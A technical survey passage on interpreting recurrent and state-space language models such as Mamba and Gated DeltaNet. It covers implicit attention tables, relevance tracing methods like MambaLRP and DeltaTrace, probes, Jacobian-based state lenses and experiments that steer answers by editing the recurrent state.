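In the two-pair example, k₁ is (1, 0), k₂ is (0.6, 0.8) and both writes are at full strength. Reading with k₁ starts from r = (1, 0). The second token gets weight k₂·r = 0.6. Subtracting 0.6 k₂ leaves r = (0.64, −0.48), and the first token gets weight k₁·r = 0.64. The readout is therefore 0.64 v₁ + 0.6 v₂ = (0.64, 0.6), the same as multiplying the matrix by k₁ directly. *Log-Linear Attention* (2025) gives a formula for Gated DeltaNet that produces every row of the table at once, but it requires inverting a matrix of key overlaps.

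These weights add up to 1.24. Cerruti and colleagues note that plain linear attention, unlike softmax attention, doesn't rescale the weights for each query. A weight of 0.6 therefore doesn't mean that 60% of the output came from that token.

Weights can also be negative. With plain addition, this happens when a key and a query point in roughly opposite directions. With the delta rule, it can happen even when no two vectors point in opposite directions. Reading the same memory with the query (0, 1) gives weight 0.8 to the second token and −0.48 to the first, because the second write subtracted some of v₁ along k₂, and this query overlaps with k₂. Two large weights with opposite signs can cancel if their tokens' value vectors are similar, so a large weight doesn't guarantee a large net effect.

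### From thousands of tables to one heat map

Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, derived the state-space weights for Mamba-1 and built heat maps from them. The first difficulty was the number of tables, because Mamba-1 runs a separate recurrence for each channel and so has a separate table for each. Each of these tables is a sum of N simpler ones, one for each number in the channel's state. The smallest vision model they examined has 384 channels per layer, while a transformer of comparable size has three attention heads. Counting the simpler tables, the Mamba model has 128N times as many per layer as the transformer.

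Ali and colleagues combined the tables in three ways:

- **Averaging.** They averaged the tables over channels and layers.
- **Rollout.** They averaged over the channels in each layer, added the identity matrix to represent the residual stream, and multiplied the layers' tables together. If position 5 draws on position 3 in one layer, and position 3 drew on position 1 in the layer below, the multiplication links position 5 to position 1.
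- **Attribution.** Before multiplying the layers together, they weighted each layer's table by gradients, which measure how sensitive the score for a chosen answer is to that layer's output. They kept only the positive entries.

All three lose information when they average signed weights. Weights of 0.5 and −0.5 in two channels average to zero, even if both channels depend heavily on the token. Ali and colleagues plotted absolute values, which show the size of a weight but not its sign.

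Ali and colleagues tested the maps mainly on image classifiers, where the tokens are patches of a picture. In the perturbation test, they blacked out between 10% and 90% of the pixels and measured the area under the accuracy curve. If the map is good, accuracy should fall quickly when the highest-ranked pixels are removed first and slowly when the lowest-ranked are removed first. With rollout, Mamba scored 18.8 and 41.9 in these two tests, so the ranking contained information about what the model used. A transformer scored 20.6 and 43.5 with its own rollout maps. Ali and colleagues warn against using these results to rank the models. Mamba's scores were mostly lower in both tests, which may only mean that it handles black patches less well.

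The segmentation test compared the maps with the true outlines of the objects in the pictures. The measure was the area the map and the object share, divided by the total area they cover together. Mamba's rollout maps reached 51.5% and the transformer's 47.9%. With attribution, the transformer did better than Mamba on this measure and on both perturbation scores.

Overlap with an outline is indirect evidence, since a classifier may rely on the background. The result also depends on the measure. Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Human and Model Attention*, compared heat maps from a vision Mamba with records of where people looked. In some cases, the two covered almost the same area but had almost no linear correlation. Their maps came from a relevance method, which passes a score backward through the layers, but the same disagreement between measures can arise with any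 heat map.

The evidence from text was more limited. Ali and colleagues classified film reviews with a 130-million-parameter Mamba and with BERT, an older transformer, and removed or restored words in order of relevance. Attribution performed about as well on Mamba as the corresponding method did on BERT. In one negative review, the Mamba map put most weight on the "1" in a rating of 1/10. Others have since applied the maps in new fields, sometimes with little testing. *Evaluating protein binding interfaces with PUMBA* (Shirali and Narasimhan, 2025) used them to explain a model that scores how proteins fit together, and illustrated this with a single protein complex.

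### Adding the convolution and the gate

The recurrence is only one part of a Mamba layer. The layer first applies the short convolution and an activation function called SiLU, then runs the recurrence and multiplies the result by an output gate computed from the current token. This gate is separate from the decay gate inside the recurrence. Ali and colleagues leave the convolution and activation out of their tables, and they account for the output gate only in their attribution method, through the gradients.

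The same three researchers filled the gap later that year. Wolf, Zimerman and Ali (2024), in *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation*, write each part as a matrix and multiply them:

H = G a Z M

M is the convolution, which spreads each position over its neighbours. Z is the activation, a is the table of unrolled weights and G is the output gate. The activation can be written as a matrix because SiLU(z) equals z times a number between 0 and 1 that depends on z. Once the model has processed the text, that number is known and can go on the diagonal of Z. Apart from constant terms, which Wolf and colleagues ignore, multiplying the inputs by H gives exactly the layer's output. They extend the construction to Mamba-2 and several other recurrent designs, including RWKV and Griffin.

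The fuller table gave better heat maps. With attribution, the results on the same image tests were:

| | Mamba, recurrence only | Mamba, all parts | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-ranked pixels masked first (lower is better) | 16.6 | 11.4 | 15.4 |
| Lowest-ranked pixels masked first (higher is better) | 39.6 | 51.3 | 48.1 |
| Overlap with object outline (higher is better) | 54.2% | 62.5% | 60.6% |

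On Mamba language models with 1.3 and 2.8 billion parameters, the gains were about 2% on a test that restores words in order of relevance and 10% to 13% on one that removes them.

Wolf and colleagues also removed the parts one at a time and measured the overlap with object outlines. The overlap was 62.4% without the activation, 55.8% without the output gate, and 53.2% with the recurrence alone. It fell to 50.6% without the convolution but with the gate and activation still in place. So including more of the layer in the table can make the map worse, and two people can get different maps from the same model and input if they include different parts.

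The convolution is especially important for stored facts. When the small Mamba models of Arora and colleagues read C 3 F, they often stored the link between C and 3 at F. A table of the recurrence alone would put the weight on F, which is not part of the fact. Including the convolution spreads that weight over F, 3 and C.

### Measuring each token's contribution

A large weight on a tiny value adds little to the output. *LaTIM* (Pitorro and Treviso, 2025) therefore calculates the whole vector that token j adds to the layer's output at position i, across all channels and including the convolution, output gate and final projection. Combining the channels also reduces the number of tables, which they consider unmanageable in a 370-million-parameter Mamba-1 with 48 layers and a width of 1,024. LaTIM then reduces each vector to one score. The simplest version uses the vector's length. ALTI measures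 how much closer the vector brings the sum to the layer's actual output. ALTI-Logit measures how far the vector pushes the model toward the word it produced, and combines the layers.

LaTIM works on Mamba-1 and Mamba-2, but the SiLU activation makes its decomposition inexact. The convolution sums contributions from several tokens before applying SiLU, whereas Pitorro and Treviso apply SiLU to each contribution separately, which generally gives a different result. If two tokens each contribute 1, the layer computes SiLU(2) = 1.76, but the separate terms add up to only 0.73 + 0.73 = 1.46, so the decomposition omits part of the output. Wolf and colleagues' unified formulation would assign 0.88 to each token and preserve the full output. Pitorro and Treviso compared LaTIM with the earlier tables of Ali and colleagues and with a relevance method called MambaLRP, but not with the unified formulation,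 so their results don't show which of the two is better.

Pitorro and Treviso first tested models with 13 million parameters, trained to repeat a string of 50 tokens. Each copied token should depend on its original, so a correct table has a diagonal line. They scored the tables by average precision, which is 1 if all the expected cells rank above all the others. For Mamba-2, LaTIM using vector length scored 0.86 and the table of Ali and colleagues scored 0.49. The gap was smaller for Mamba-1, where the best version of LaTIM scored 0.47 and the table of Ali and colleagues scored 0.36. Pitorro and Treviso also counted the neighbouring diagonals as correct, partly because the heat maps showed that the models used them, so the cells counted as correct depend to some extent on the methods being tested.

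The second test used translation into English and compared each method's output with a reference alignment, a list of which source word corresponds to which English word. On German sentences, LaTIM using vector length had error rates between 0.44 and 0.52, while the tables of Ali and colleagues had 0.84 or 0.85. These figures are for each method's best layer, which an inspector couldn't identify without the reference alignments. When the methods combined all the layers of Mamba-1 into one map, MambaLRP did better than ALTI-Logit, with error rates of 0.47 and 0.50 for the two model sizes against 0.69 and 0.68.

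Pitorro and Treviso also retrained a Mamba-2 model without the activation that had made the decomposition approximate, so that it became exact. Translation quality hardly changed (83.3 against 83.4 on a standard scale), and the alignment error went from 0.47 to 0.46. The approximation therefore seems to account for little of the remaining error. A developer can remove the activation when designing a model to be inspected, but this isn't an option for someone examining a model already in use.

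A third set of experiments looked at failures of recall. In one example, a text gave one number for "determined-consignment" and another for "itchy-obligation". When prompted for the second number, the model gave the first. LaTIM's map highlighted both numbers, while the table of Ali and colleagues also highlighted phrases such as "number for". LaTIM's map is cleaner, but it doesn't explain the mistake, because it shows a strong connection between both numbers and the answer without showing which label the model had stored with which number.

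### What a weight leaves out

The two-pair example has the same problem. The weights of 0.64 and 0.6 make the two sources look almost equally important, and the table doesn't show that the first is the answer and the second is crosstalk.

A token can also determine an output without showing up as a contributor. Suppose the second token in a delta-rule layer has the same key as the first, a value of zero and full write strength. It erases the first value completely. Reading with that key then gives weight 0 to the first token and weight 1 to the second, whose value is zero. Neither token contributes to the readout, although the second caused it to be zero. Similarly, a Mamba token whose decay gate is close to zero wipes out the state, but the table shows only that the earlier tokens have small weights. The table also treats all the gates as fixed numbers, but changing a token would change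 its gates. Blocking the path between two tokens and running the model again is a more direct test of whether that path matters.

Delta-rule layers, such as those in Qwen3.8-27B and Kimi K3, need this kind of testing most, because erasing is part of every write. Pitorro and Treviso expect their method to carry over to DeltaNet, but neither they nor Wolf and colleagues tested it there.

The table's size is a smaller obstacle. The full table for 100,000 tokens has about 5 billion entries per head, and it grows quadratically with the number of tokens, which recurrent layers were meant to avoid. But someone inspecting one output needs only one row. In Qwen3.8-27B, that row has 100,000 weights in each of 2,304 heads, or about 230 million numbers, and the backward calculation produces them in a single pass.

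That pass needs the key and gates of every token, so the inspector must have the text and replay it. The weights can't be recovered from a saved state alone, because different keys and values can produce the same matrix. In the two-pair example, the second token's weight in a readout at k₁ is 0.6 if the additive matrix came from the original pairs, but 0 if it came from the alternative pairs with perpendicular keys.

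## Tracing an output backward through the recurrent state

An implicit attention matrix describes one layer, so connecting an output token to an input token requires combining many matrices. Relevance propagation doesn't use these matrices. It starts from the model's score for its answer and passes that score backward, one operation at a time, until every input token has a share of it.

### Conservation

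Under a rule called conservation, the shares passed back at each operation must add up to the amount that arrived. Suppose a unit computes y = 2x₁ + 3x₂ from x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2, so y = 8. If y carries 4 points of the final score, x₁ receives 1 point and x₂ receives 3, because they contributed 2 and 6 of the 8.

For weighted sums like this one, multiplying each input by the final score's gradient with respect to it gives that input's share. This method, called gradient × input, takes only one forward pass and one backward pass through the model.

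Conservation is only a check on the bookkeeping. A method that gave the whole score to the first token would satisfy it too.

### Where the plain rule fails in Mamba

Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024), in *MambaLRP*, found three operations in Mamba-1 at which gradient × input does not conserve the score.

The SiLU activation multiplies its input x by σ(x), a factor that itself depends on x. An input of 2 gives an output of 1.76. The gradient at that point is 1.09 because it also counts the effect of x on σ(x), so gradient × input assigns the input a relevance of 2.18, more than the output. MambaLRP treats σ(2) = 0.88 as a constant, so the input receives 0.88 × 2 = 1.76, the same as the output.

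The state update sₜ = Aₜ sₜ₋₁ + Bₜ xₜ has a similar problem, because the layer computes Aₜ, Bₜ and Cₜ from the input. A plain gradient counts a token once for what it writes and again for its effect on these factors. If Bₜ equaled xₜ, for example, the write would be xₜ², and gradient × input would return twice that amount. MambaLRP avoids this by holding all three factors constant at their computed values. If an entry in the new state is 4, with 3 from the old state and 1 from the token, the old state receives three quarters of that entry's relevance and the token receives one quarter. MambaLRP then splits the old state's share in the same way at the previous step.

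With the factors frozen, token j contributes aᵢⱼ xⱼ to readout i, where aᵢⱼ is that token's weight in the implicit attention matrix. The two approaches therefore give the same attributions inside the recurrence, and neither attributes any of the readout to a token for closing the decay gate.

The third operation is the output gate. Once the other two fixes are in place, the gate and the readout it multiplies are both proportional to the input, so their product is quadratic in the input and gradient × input doubles the relevance. MambaLRP corrects this by assigning half of the product's relevance to each factor.

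A researcher marks the frozen quantities as constants and then runs gradient × input. On a Mamba model with 130 million parameters, this took 0.031 seconds per text, about the same as plain gradient × input. Integrated Gradients, an older method that repeats the calculation at many points, took 0.97 seconds. MambaLRP still loses a little relevance, because some layers add constants that don't come from any input.

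### Deleting and inserting tokens

Researchers check whether the right tokens received the shares by changing the input and watching the output. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) defined two such tests for image classifiers in *RISE*. The deletion test removes the highest-ranked pixels first. It works like the perturbation test of Ali and colleagues, but tracks the probability of the predicted class instead of accuracy. A smaller area under the probability curve is better. The insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and adds the highest-ranked pixels first, so a larger area is better.

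Both tests feed the model inputs unlike anything it was trained on. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that a classifier may mistake an oval patch revealed on a plain background for a balloon. The choice of test also affects which maps score well. According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), deletion begins close to the real input while insertion begins far from it, and maps that spread importance widely tend to do better on insertion.

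Rezaei Jafari and colleagues measured the area under the curve twice, once removing the least relevant parts first and once removing the most relevant parts first, and subtracted the second area from the first. Removing the least relevant parts first is the insertion test run backward, so the difference combines both tests. A higher difference is better, and a random ranking scores about zero.

| | Film reviews, Mamba-130M | Medical biographies, Mamba-2.8B | Images, vision Mamba |
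|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | −0.01 | −0.04 | 0.00 |
| Gradient × input | 0.08 | −1.43 | −0.02 |
| Attribution method of Ali and colleagues | 1.19 | 5.33 | 2.68 |
| MambaLRP | 1.98 | 7.08 | 4.72 |

MambaLRP came first in all 13 combinations of model and dataset. The fix for the state update mattered most. Without it, the score fell to 0.58 on film reviews and 0.14 on images, while leaving out the SiLU fix lowered the score very little. The comparison doesn't include the fuller implicit attention tables of Wolf and colleagues.

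MambaLRP did badly in one outside test, Pitorro and Treviso's string-copying task. It ranked the expected source tokens slightly worse than chance (0.40, where chance is 0.5), while every version of LaTIM scored at least 0.85. On translation, MambaLRP beat the LaTIM version that combines layers, so it is hard to say which method is better in general.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues hid a passkey, 6300, in a long text that also contained the sentence "Pass the key to room 6300". A Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters produced the right passkey, but MambaLRP traced its last three digits to the room number. An auditor who checked only the answer would have counted this as successful retrieval.

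### Passing a change back through Gated DeltaNet

MambaLRP has no rule for delta-rule layers. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides one and also assigns a share of the attribution to the gates.

The method runs the model twice on the same stored response, once with the original prompt and once with the end-of-text token in place of every prompt token to be explained. The difference in the response's log-probability between the two runs, ΔF, is the amount to divide among those prompt tokens.

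An ordinary gradient can't divide ΔF exactly among the tokens, because it describes only very small changes. DeltaTrace instead uses the slope of the straight line between the two runs. If the input to a SiLU goes from 0 in the masked run to 2 in the original, the output rises by 1.76 and the slope is 0.88. MambaLRP gives the same number here because its SiLU rule amounts to a comparison with zero. Each operation's slopes account for its whole change in output, so the token scores add up to ΔF. Constant terms cancel between the two runs, so they cause no leak.

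In a Gated DeltaNet layer, one token's update and readout break down into five small operations:

Tₜ = αₜ Sₜ₋₁ (the memory that survives decay)

rₜ = Tₜ kₜ (what it returns for the new key)

uₜ = βₜ (vₜ − rₜ) (the correction)

Sₜ = Tₜ + uₜ kₜᵀ (the new memory)

oₜ = Sₜ qₜ (the readout)

The backward pass goes through them in reverse:

1. The slopes for the readout oₜ go to the query and to Sₜ, where they join the slopes coming back from later tokens.
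2. From Sₜ they go to the surviving memory Tₜ, the correction uₜ and the key.
3. From uₜ they go to the value, the write gate βₜ and, with the sign reversed, rₜ.
4. From rₜ they go to the key and to Tₜ.
5. From Tₜ they go to the decay gate αₜ and to Sₜ₋₁, where the same steps begin for the previous token.

Tracing a readout at token 5,000 back to what token 10 wrote therefore means going through 4,990 updates. If the gates and keys were the same in both runs, each update would multiply the memory's slopes by αₜ(I − βₜ kₜ kₜᵀ), the same factor that appears in the unrolled delta rule. At each update, some of the contribution can also go to that token's key, value and gates, and from there to the tokens that produced them.

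### Why DeltaTrace averages two decompositions

Most of these operations multiply two factors that both change between the runs, and the resulting change in the product can be divided exactly between them in more than one way. Suppose a number in the old memory is 0 and the decay gate is 0.9 in the masked run, while in the original run they are 10 and 0.5. The amount that survives the gate is 0 in the masked run and 5 in the original.

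| | Share of the old content | Share of the gate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original gate, masked content | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | 0 × (−0.4) = 0 | 5 |
| Masked gate, original content | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 10 × (−0.4) = −4 | 5 |
| Average | 7 | −2 | 5 |

The first row hides the gate's effect completely. Liang and colleagues carry both versions through a layer's whole sequence of memory updates and average the resulting slopes, so neither run takes priority. The average is still a convention, because a long chain of products has many other exact decompositions, and two methods could give the same ΔF but different scores for the same token.

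### What a signed score means

The −2 in the table comes from the gate. If the response depended on content that the gate removed, the token that lowered the gate would receive a negative score. A positive score means that a token made the stored response more likely than the masked version did, and a negative score means less likely. Scores are in nats (natural-log units), so a score of −2 means the probability was multiplied by about 0.14.

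Suppose a text first puts a meeting on Monday and later moves it to Thursday, and the model still answers "Monday". The later sentence would probably have a negative score, because it worked against that answer. If the model answers "Thursday", an inspector can look for what suppressed "Monday" by using "Monday" as the fixed response and checking for negative scores. The sign alone wouldn't show whether the later sentence erased the earlier entry or strengthened a rival answer.

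A token's score also does not measure the effect of removing that token alone. If a text states a fact twice, removing either statement may change nothing, because the other remains. DeltaTrace masks both statements together and divides the joint effect between them.

### Results on reasoning models

Attribution is harder when a model writes out its reasoning. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, applied a relevance method to answers from the transformer Qwen3-8B. When the model reasoned before answering, the share of relevance on its own generated tokens rose from about 80% to over 90%, and the fraction of the key input tokens that ranked in the top 10% fell from 26% to 9%. Their method, FlashTrace, traces the answer to the reasoning tokens, then traces the important ones further back. But *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) argues that a limited number of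 such steps can still leave too little weight on the original evidence.

DeltaTrace can score the reasoning and the answer together and divide the whole difference among the prompt tokens, but in a long response, most of the score may concern the wording of the reasoning. If DeltaTrace scores only the answer, the reasoning stays in place in both runs, so masking the prompt may change little when the reasoning already states the answer.

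Liang and colleagues tested 1,243 examples from 13 retrieval and reasoning tasks on Qwen3-8B and on the hybrid Qwen3.5-9B. On the hybrid, DeltaTrace had a better deletion score than FlashTrace on 9 of the 13 tasks, and on 12 under a stricter version that also checks the sizes of the scores.

| Task on Qwen3.5-9B | Deletion score, FlashTrace | Deletion score, DeltaTrace | Evidence found, FlashTrace | Evidence found, DeltaTrace |
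|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | 0.378 | 0.264 | – | – |
| Multi-step questions (MoreHopQA) | 0.209 | 0.143 | – | – |
| Questions combining facts (HotpotQA) | 0.215 | 0.147 | 58.3% | 95.8% |
| Tracking a variable over two steps | 0.151 | 0.110 | 67.8% | 94.2% |
| Retrieving the values of eight keys | 0.370 | 0.403 | 10.7% | 14.6% |

Lower deletion scores are better. For HotpotQA, the evidence columns give the share of questions for which the method found every supporting fact within 30% of the text. For the last two tasks, they give the share of evidence tokens among the top-ranked 10%. Both methods missed most of the evidence when the model had to retrieve eight values.

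The deletion test favors DeltaTrace because it masks tokens with the same marker as the comparison run. The tasks with marked evidence don't have this problem, and DeltaTrace was ahead on all 11 of them. But a quarter of the layers in Qwen3.5-9B use ordinary attention, so the results don't measure how accurate the Gated DeltaNet rule is by itself.

DeltaTrace needs only two forward runs and one backward pass, and it recomputes intermediate values one layer at a time to save memory. On 16 examples with Qwen3-8B, it took 11.4 seconds in total and used at most 18.8 gigabytes of memory, while FlashTrace took 12.2 seconds and used at most 21.5 gigabytes. These measurements are for a pure transformer, not for the hybrid. In recurrent layers, DeltaTrace works in chunks of 64 tokens and stores the recurrent state only at their boundaries, so storage grows in proportion to the text's length.

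### Why token scores don't reveal the form of the memory

Even perfect token scores would not show what the recurrent state contained. If "mango" and "wood" both score highly, the state may have held the pair, the word "wood" alone, or only the information that the question was about mangoes.

In *Who Asks, Who Answers*, Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) found the last of these in Qwen3.5-9B. Their prompts listed eight pairs, such as mango=wood, and asked for the value of one key. Just before the final token, they replaced the recurrent states of layers 16 to 18 with those from a prompt that asked about a different key in the same list. The model then answered the other prompt's question in 99% of cases. Replacing the states of either of two earlier groups of recurrent layers had no effect. The state encoded which entry to look up, and layer 19, an attention layer, used this to fetch the value from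 the KV cache.

DeltaTrace could help narrow down where the information was. Its contributions add up to ΔF at every intermediate stage, so an inspector could calculate how much of ΔF passed a given point in the text through the recurrent states and how much through the cache. The calculation would not show what the information was.

Removing a layer and checking whether the answer changes can also mislead. When Zeng and colleagues removed the recurrent computation of layers 16 to 18, layer 19's attention to the correct entry fell from 0.83 to 0.06, but the model still answered every question correctly because later attention layers compensated. In the 27-billion-parameter version, replacing the outputs of any single group of recurrent layers failed to redirect the answer, but replacing those of several groups together worked in 98% of cases.

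## Translating the recurrent state into words

Token scores trace an answer back to the text, but an inspector may also want to know what the state contained when the model answered. The simplest tool is a probe trained on states whose contents the researcher already knows.

### Training a classifier on the state

Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Beyond State Capacity*, used probes to find out why Mamba-2 models often fail to look up an entry in a list, even when the question comes before the list. They named a person, then gave two models, with 7.3 and 8 billion parameters, a list of names and professions. They trained a linear probe on each layer's states at later entries to pick that person's profession out of 20. When a word such as "target" marked the right entry in the list, the probes recovered the profession more reliably and from earlier layers.

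The same marker more than doubled the larger model's accuracy on long lists of phone numbers. This suggests that the model had failed to store the entry properly without the marker. When Yarden and colleagues copied the gate values for the phone number's ten digits from the marked run into the unmarked one, accuracy rose almost to the level of the marked run, which supports this explanation.

A failed probe is harder to interpret. In *Lost in State Space*, Wagh and Singh (2026) trained a probe to separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences using the final state of a Mamba model with 130 million parameters. It labelled all 1,043 test sentences grammatical, including the 322 that were not. States from unrelated sentences pointed in almost the same direction, with an average cosine of 0.9999, and Wagh and Singh concluded that the probe's input was effectively constant. But they had first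 averaged the 16 numbers that the model keeps for each channel. The layer weights those numbers differently at each token, so the averaging may have removed much of the content. States averaged in the same way gave 79.0% accuracy at telling positive from negative film reviews, which would not be possible if the input were constant.

Even a successful probe recovers only the kind of information it was trained to predict, so someone who doesn't know what a state might contain would need a different tool.

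### From classifiers to lenses

A lens gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and the highest-scoring tokens serve as a description of the internal vector. The logit lens multiplies the residual stream at a middle layer by the unembedding matrix W, which normally turns the final layer's vector into scores for the next token. The tuned lens first applies a correction for each layer, trained so that the lens's output matches the model's final prediction. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) found that both lenses work on Mamba and RWKV, and that the tuned lens predicts better at every layer. They applied these lenses only to the residual stream. The recurrent state has a different size and coordinates, so W doesn't fit it.

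Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, calculate the correction from the model itself. Let hₜ be the residual vector at some layer and token t, and let zᵤ be the final layer's vector at token u. If hₜ changes by a small amount δ, then zᵤ changes by approximately (∂zᵤ/∂hₜ) δ. The matrix ∂zᵤ/∂hₜ, called a Jacobian, contains the sensitivity of each number in zᵤ to each number in hₜ. The Jacobian lens adds up these matrices for the current and all later tokens, and averages the result over starting positions and about 1,000 texts:

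J = average of Σᵤ≥ₜ ∂zᵤ/∂hₜ

scores = W norm(J hₜ)

Here norm is the rescaling the model applies before W. On a single text, the derivative depends on how the model uses the vector in that context. Averaging over texts leaves the words that the vector generally makes more likely, now or later.

In Claude Sonnet 4.5, a transformer, the lens revealed concepts that were in neither the prompt nor the answer. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", it showed "spider" at middle layers. The lens also supplies a direction in the residual stream for each word, and swapping the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction changed the answer from 8 to 6. According to Gurnee and colleagues, the tuned lens tends to show the final answer too early and miss intermediate steps such as "spider".

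### Extending the lens to the recurrent state

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, applied the same idea to the state sₜ of a Mamba layer. They flatten the state into one long list of numbers and calculate how the sum of the final-layer vectors, Z = Σᵤ zᵤ, depends on it. With the layer written as sₜ = Aₜ sₜ₋₁ + Bₜ xₜ and yₜ = Cₜ sₜ, the state can affect Z in two ways. It affects the current readout yₜ, and it affects the next state sₜ₊₁. The derivative through the current readout alone is

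rₜ = (∂Z/∂yₜ) Cₜ

Averaging rₜ over positions and texts gives the readout-only lens. The full-path lens averages gₜ, which also counts the route through later states:

gₜ = rₜ + gₜ₊₁ Aₜ₊₁

The calculation starts at the last token, where gₜ equals rₜ, and works backward. Suppose the state is a single number, the decay is 0.9 at every step, and rₜ is 1 at each of three tokens. Then gₜ is 1 at the third token, 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 at the second, and 1 + 0.9 × 1.9 = 2.71 at the first. The full-path lens therefore gives more weight to parts of the state that decay slowly.

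MambaLRP had to treat the gates as constants to make its relevance scores add up. The lens doesn't need this approximation, because a layer's gates don't depend on that layer's own state. Fitting the lens also requires no labelled examples. Once fitted, it works on a saved state without the text that produced it, unlike the tracing methods above.

Both state lenses produce vectors in the final layer's coordinates, as the residual lens does, so an inspector who also has the residual stream can add a state lens's readout to the residual lens's readout.

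### Recovering unspoken concepts

Wang and Reid tested Mamba-1 with 2.8 billion parameters, Mamba-2 with 2.7 billion, and two 1.5-billion-parameter Mamba-3 models, one of which writes several outer products per token. For comparison, they used Pythia, a 2.8-billion-parameter transformer, and Nemotron 3.5, a 30-billion-parameter hybrid of Mamba-2 and attention layers with 3 billion parameters active per token. They fitted every lens on 1,000 Wikipedia passages of at most 128 tokens.

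The test consisted of 551 prompts in six families that Gurnee and colleagues had designed. As in the spider example, each prompt requires at least one known concept on the way to the answer. The score depends on the concept's best rank at any layer. It is 1 if the concept always ranks first and 0 if it never gets above rank 100, and a concept that always ranked tenth would score 0.5. For Mamba-2, the full-path lens gave these results:

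| Task family | Residual lens | State lens | Both combined | State lens, scrambled state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chains of facts | 0.475 | 0.557 | 0.679 | 0.021 |
| Multilingual questions | 0.362 | 0.615 | 0.647 | 0.056 |
| Order of operations | 0.460 | 0.795 | 0.807 | 0.164 |
| Rhymes in poetry | 0.029 | 0.101 | 0.114 | 0.049 |
| Association | 0.058 | 0.237 | 0.231 | 0.022 |
| Typo correction | 0.303 | 0.706 | 0.714 | 0.040 |

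The state lens scored higher than the residual lens on all six families. The last column gives control scores, with the state's numbers in the wrong order. These scores are low, which means that the result depends on the actual contents of the state. Only the poetry result is close to the control.

The gap on order of operations looks larger than it should because the residual Jacobian lens is a weak baseline there. The plain logit lens scored 0.647 on that family and the tuned lens 0.666. The state lens beat both on all six families.

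The result mostly held in the other recurrent models. Wang and Reid used the better of the two state lenses for each family, and the state scored higher than the residual stream on five families for Mamba-1, five for one Mamba-3 model and four for the other. Adding the state and residual readouts together improved on the residual lens alone in at least five families for every Mamba model.

### Following a concept through the text

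One prompt is about what lies north of the US state that contains the Space Needle. The prompt never mentions Seattle, but in Mamba-2 both lenses show it by the end of the word "Needle". At layer 28, the state lens then ranks Seattle first at every token until the end of the prompt. In the residual stream, Seattle drops out of the top 100 at every layer during the words "its northern border" and returns to first place at the final token. The state thus contained readable information during those words that the residual stream did not show. It is less clear whether the model needed this information, because the question depends on Washington, and "Seattle" may be an association with the Space Needle rather than a step toward the answer, Canada.

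The opposite pattern appears when Mamba-2 is prompted for the number of the month whose birthstone is the emerald. The model correctly answers 5, and "May" appears in the residual stream near the end, but "May" never enters the state lens's top 100. Someone reading only the state would have missed the concept.

For a broader test, Wang and Reid gave the models lists of 80 words (countries, first names, surnames and cities). At each comma, they counted how many earlier words were in a lens's top five at any layer, then averaged the counts over the last quarter of the list. The state lens recovered 7.5 words for Mamba-1, 6.7 for Mamba-2, 5.9 for Mamba-3 and 3.1 for Nemotron. The residual lens recovered 2.1 for Pythia. Wang and Reid also quote 0.7 for the transformer Qwen3.6-27B from their earlier work.

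These counts don't measure how much the models remember. When Wang and Reid used only some of Mamba-1's layers, they found 0.3 words instead of 7.5. A different way of extracting words from the same kind of readout yielded 18.7. The comparison with transformers is also uneven, because the residual lens does not read their KV cache. Some hits may also be luck. While a model reads a list of cities, a lens that shows likely next cities will include some that have already appeared. Wang and Reid saved only the counts, so no one can check which words the lens recovered or how far back they appeared.

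### Putting a word into the state

If the lens has found a direction that stands for "lightning", adding that direction to the state should make the model more likely to produce the word. Wang and Reid told each model that a researcher might insert a thought into its activations, and asked what the thought was about. During the question, they added a word's direction to the state at eight times the average size of the activations there. They supplied the start of the model's answer, saying it had detected a thought about a word, and checked whether the injected word was the most likely continuation.

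It was in 93 of 99 trials on Nemotron and 49 of 101 on Mamba-3, but in only 4 of 99 on Mamba-2 and none of 99 on Mamba-1. Without the injection, "lightning" ranked 18,967th on Mamba-3 and 25,338th on Nemotron. Injecting the words into the residual stream instead worked in 6 trials on Mamba-3 and in none on the other three models.

The successes show that content inserted into the state can reach the output several tokens later. They don't show that the models notice an intrusion, because the supplied text already said they had noticed one. On Nemotron, the content may also have reached the output through the KV cache, since changing the state changes what later attention layers store there.

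In a second experiment, Wang and Reid tried to replace the model's answer with another word. The prompt gave a few examples, such as a fruit and an instrument, and asked for a country. If the model was about to answer "Canada", they edited the state toward "Brazil" at every token of the prompt and counted the edit as a success if "Brazil" entered the top five.

The exchange that Gurnee and colleagues used on transformers mostly failed here. It swaps the amounts of the two directions in the vector, which moves the vector the wrong way if it already contains more of the target than of the source. Suppose the two directions are perpendicular and the state contains −2 of "Canada" and 1 of "Brazil". The exchange leaves it with 1 of "Canada" and −2 of "Brazil". Wang and Reid's sign-guarded steering always moves toward the target:

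new state = s + |s·a| (b − a)

where a is the source direction and b is the target direction, both of length one. In the example this gives −4 of "Canada" and 3 of "Brazil".

With edits to the state alone, the guarded version succeeded in 258 of 335 trials on Mamba-2, while the exchange succeeded in only one trial. Neither random edits of the same size nor the reversed guarded edit ever worked on that model, so the direction of the edit matters. Its size matters too, because successes fell to 49 when Wang and Reid limited the edit to a small fixed fraction of the state's size, although the target still moved up the ranking in 332 of the 335 trials. Editing the state and the residual stream together worked in 333 trials on Mamba-2 and in all 621 on Nemotron.

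### Making the model reason with the word

Getting a model to output "Newton" is different from getting it to reason about Newton. In one of the 90 two-hop questions, the model has to give Einstein's first name. If an edit replaces the concept of Einstein with that of Newton, the answer should become "Isaac". Under guarded edits to both the state and the residual stream, all four recurrent models answered "Newton" instead.

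The table gives the results for the state alone. The Mamba-3 column is for the model that writes one outer product per token, and the last two rows use sign-guarded steering.

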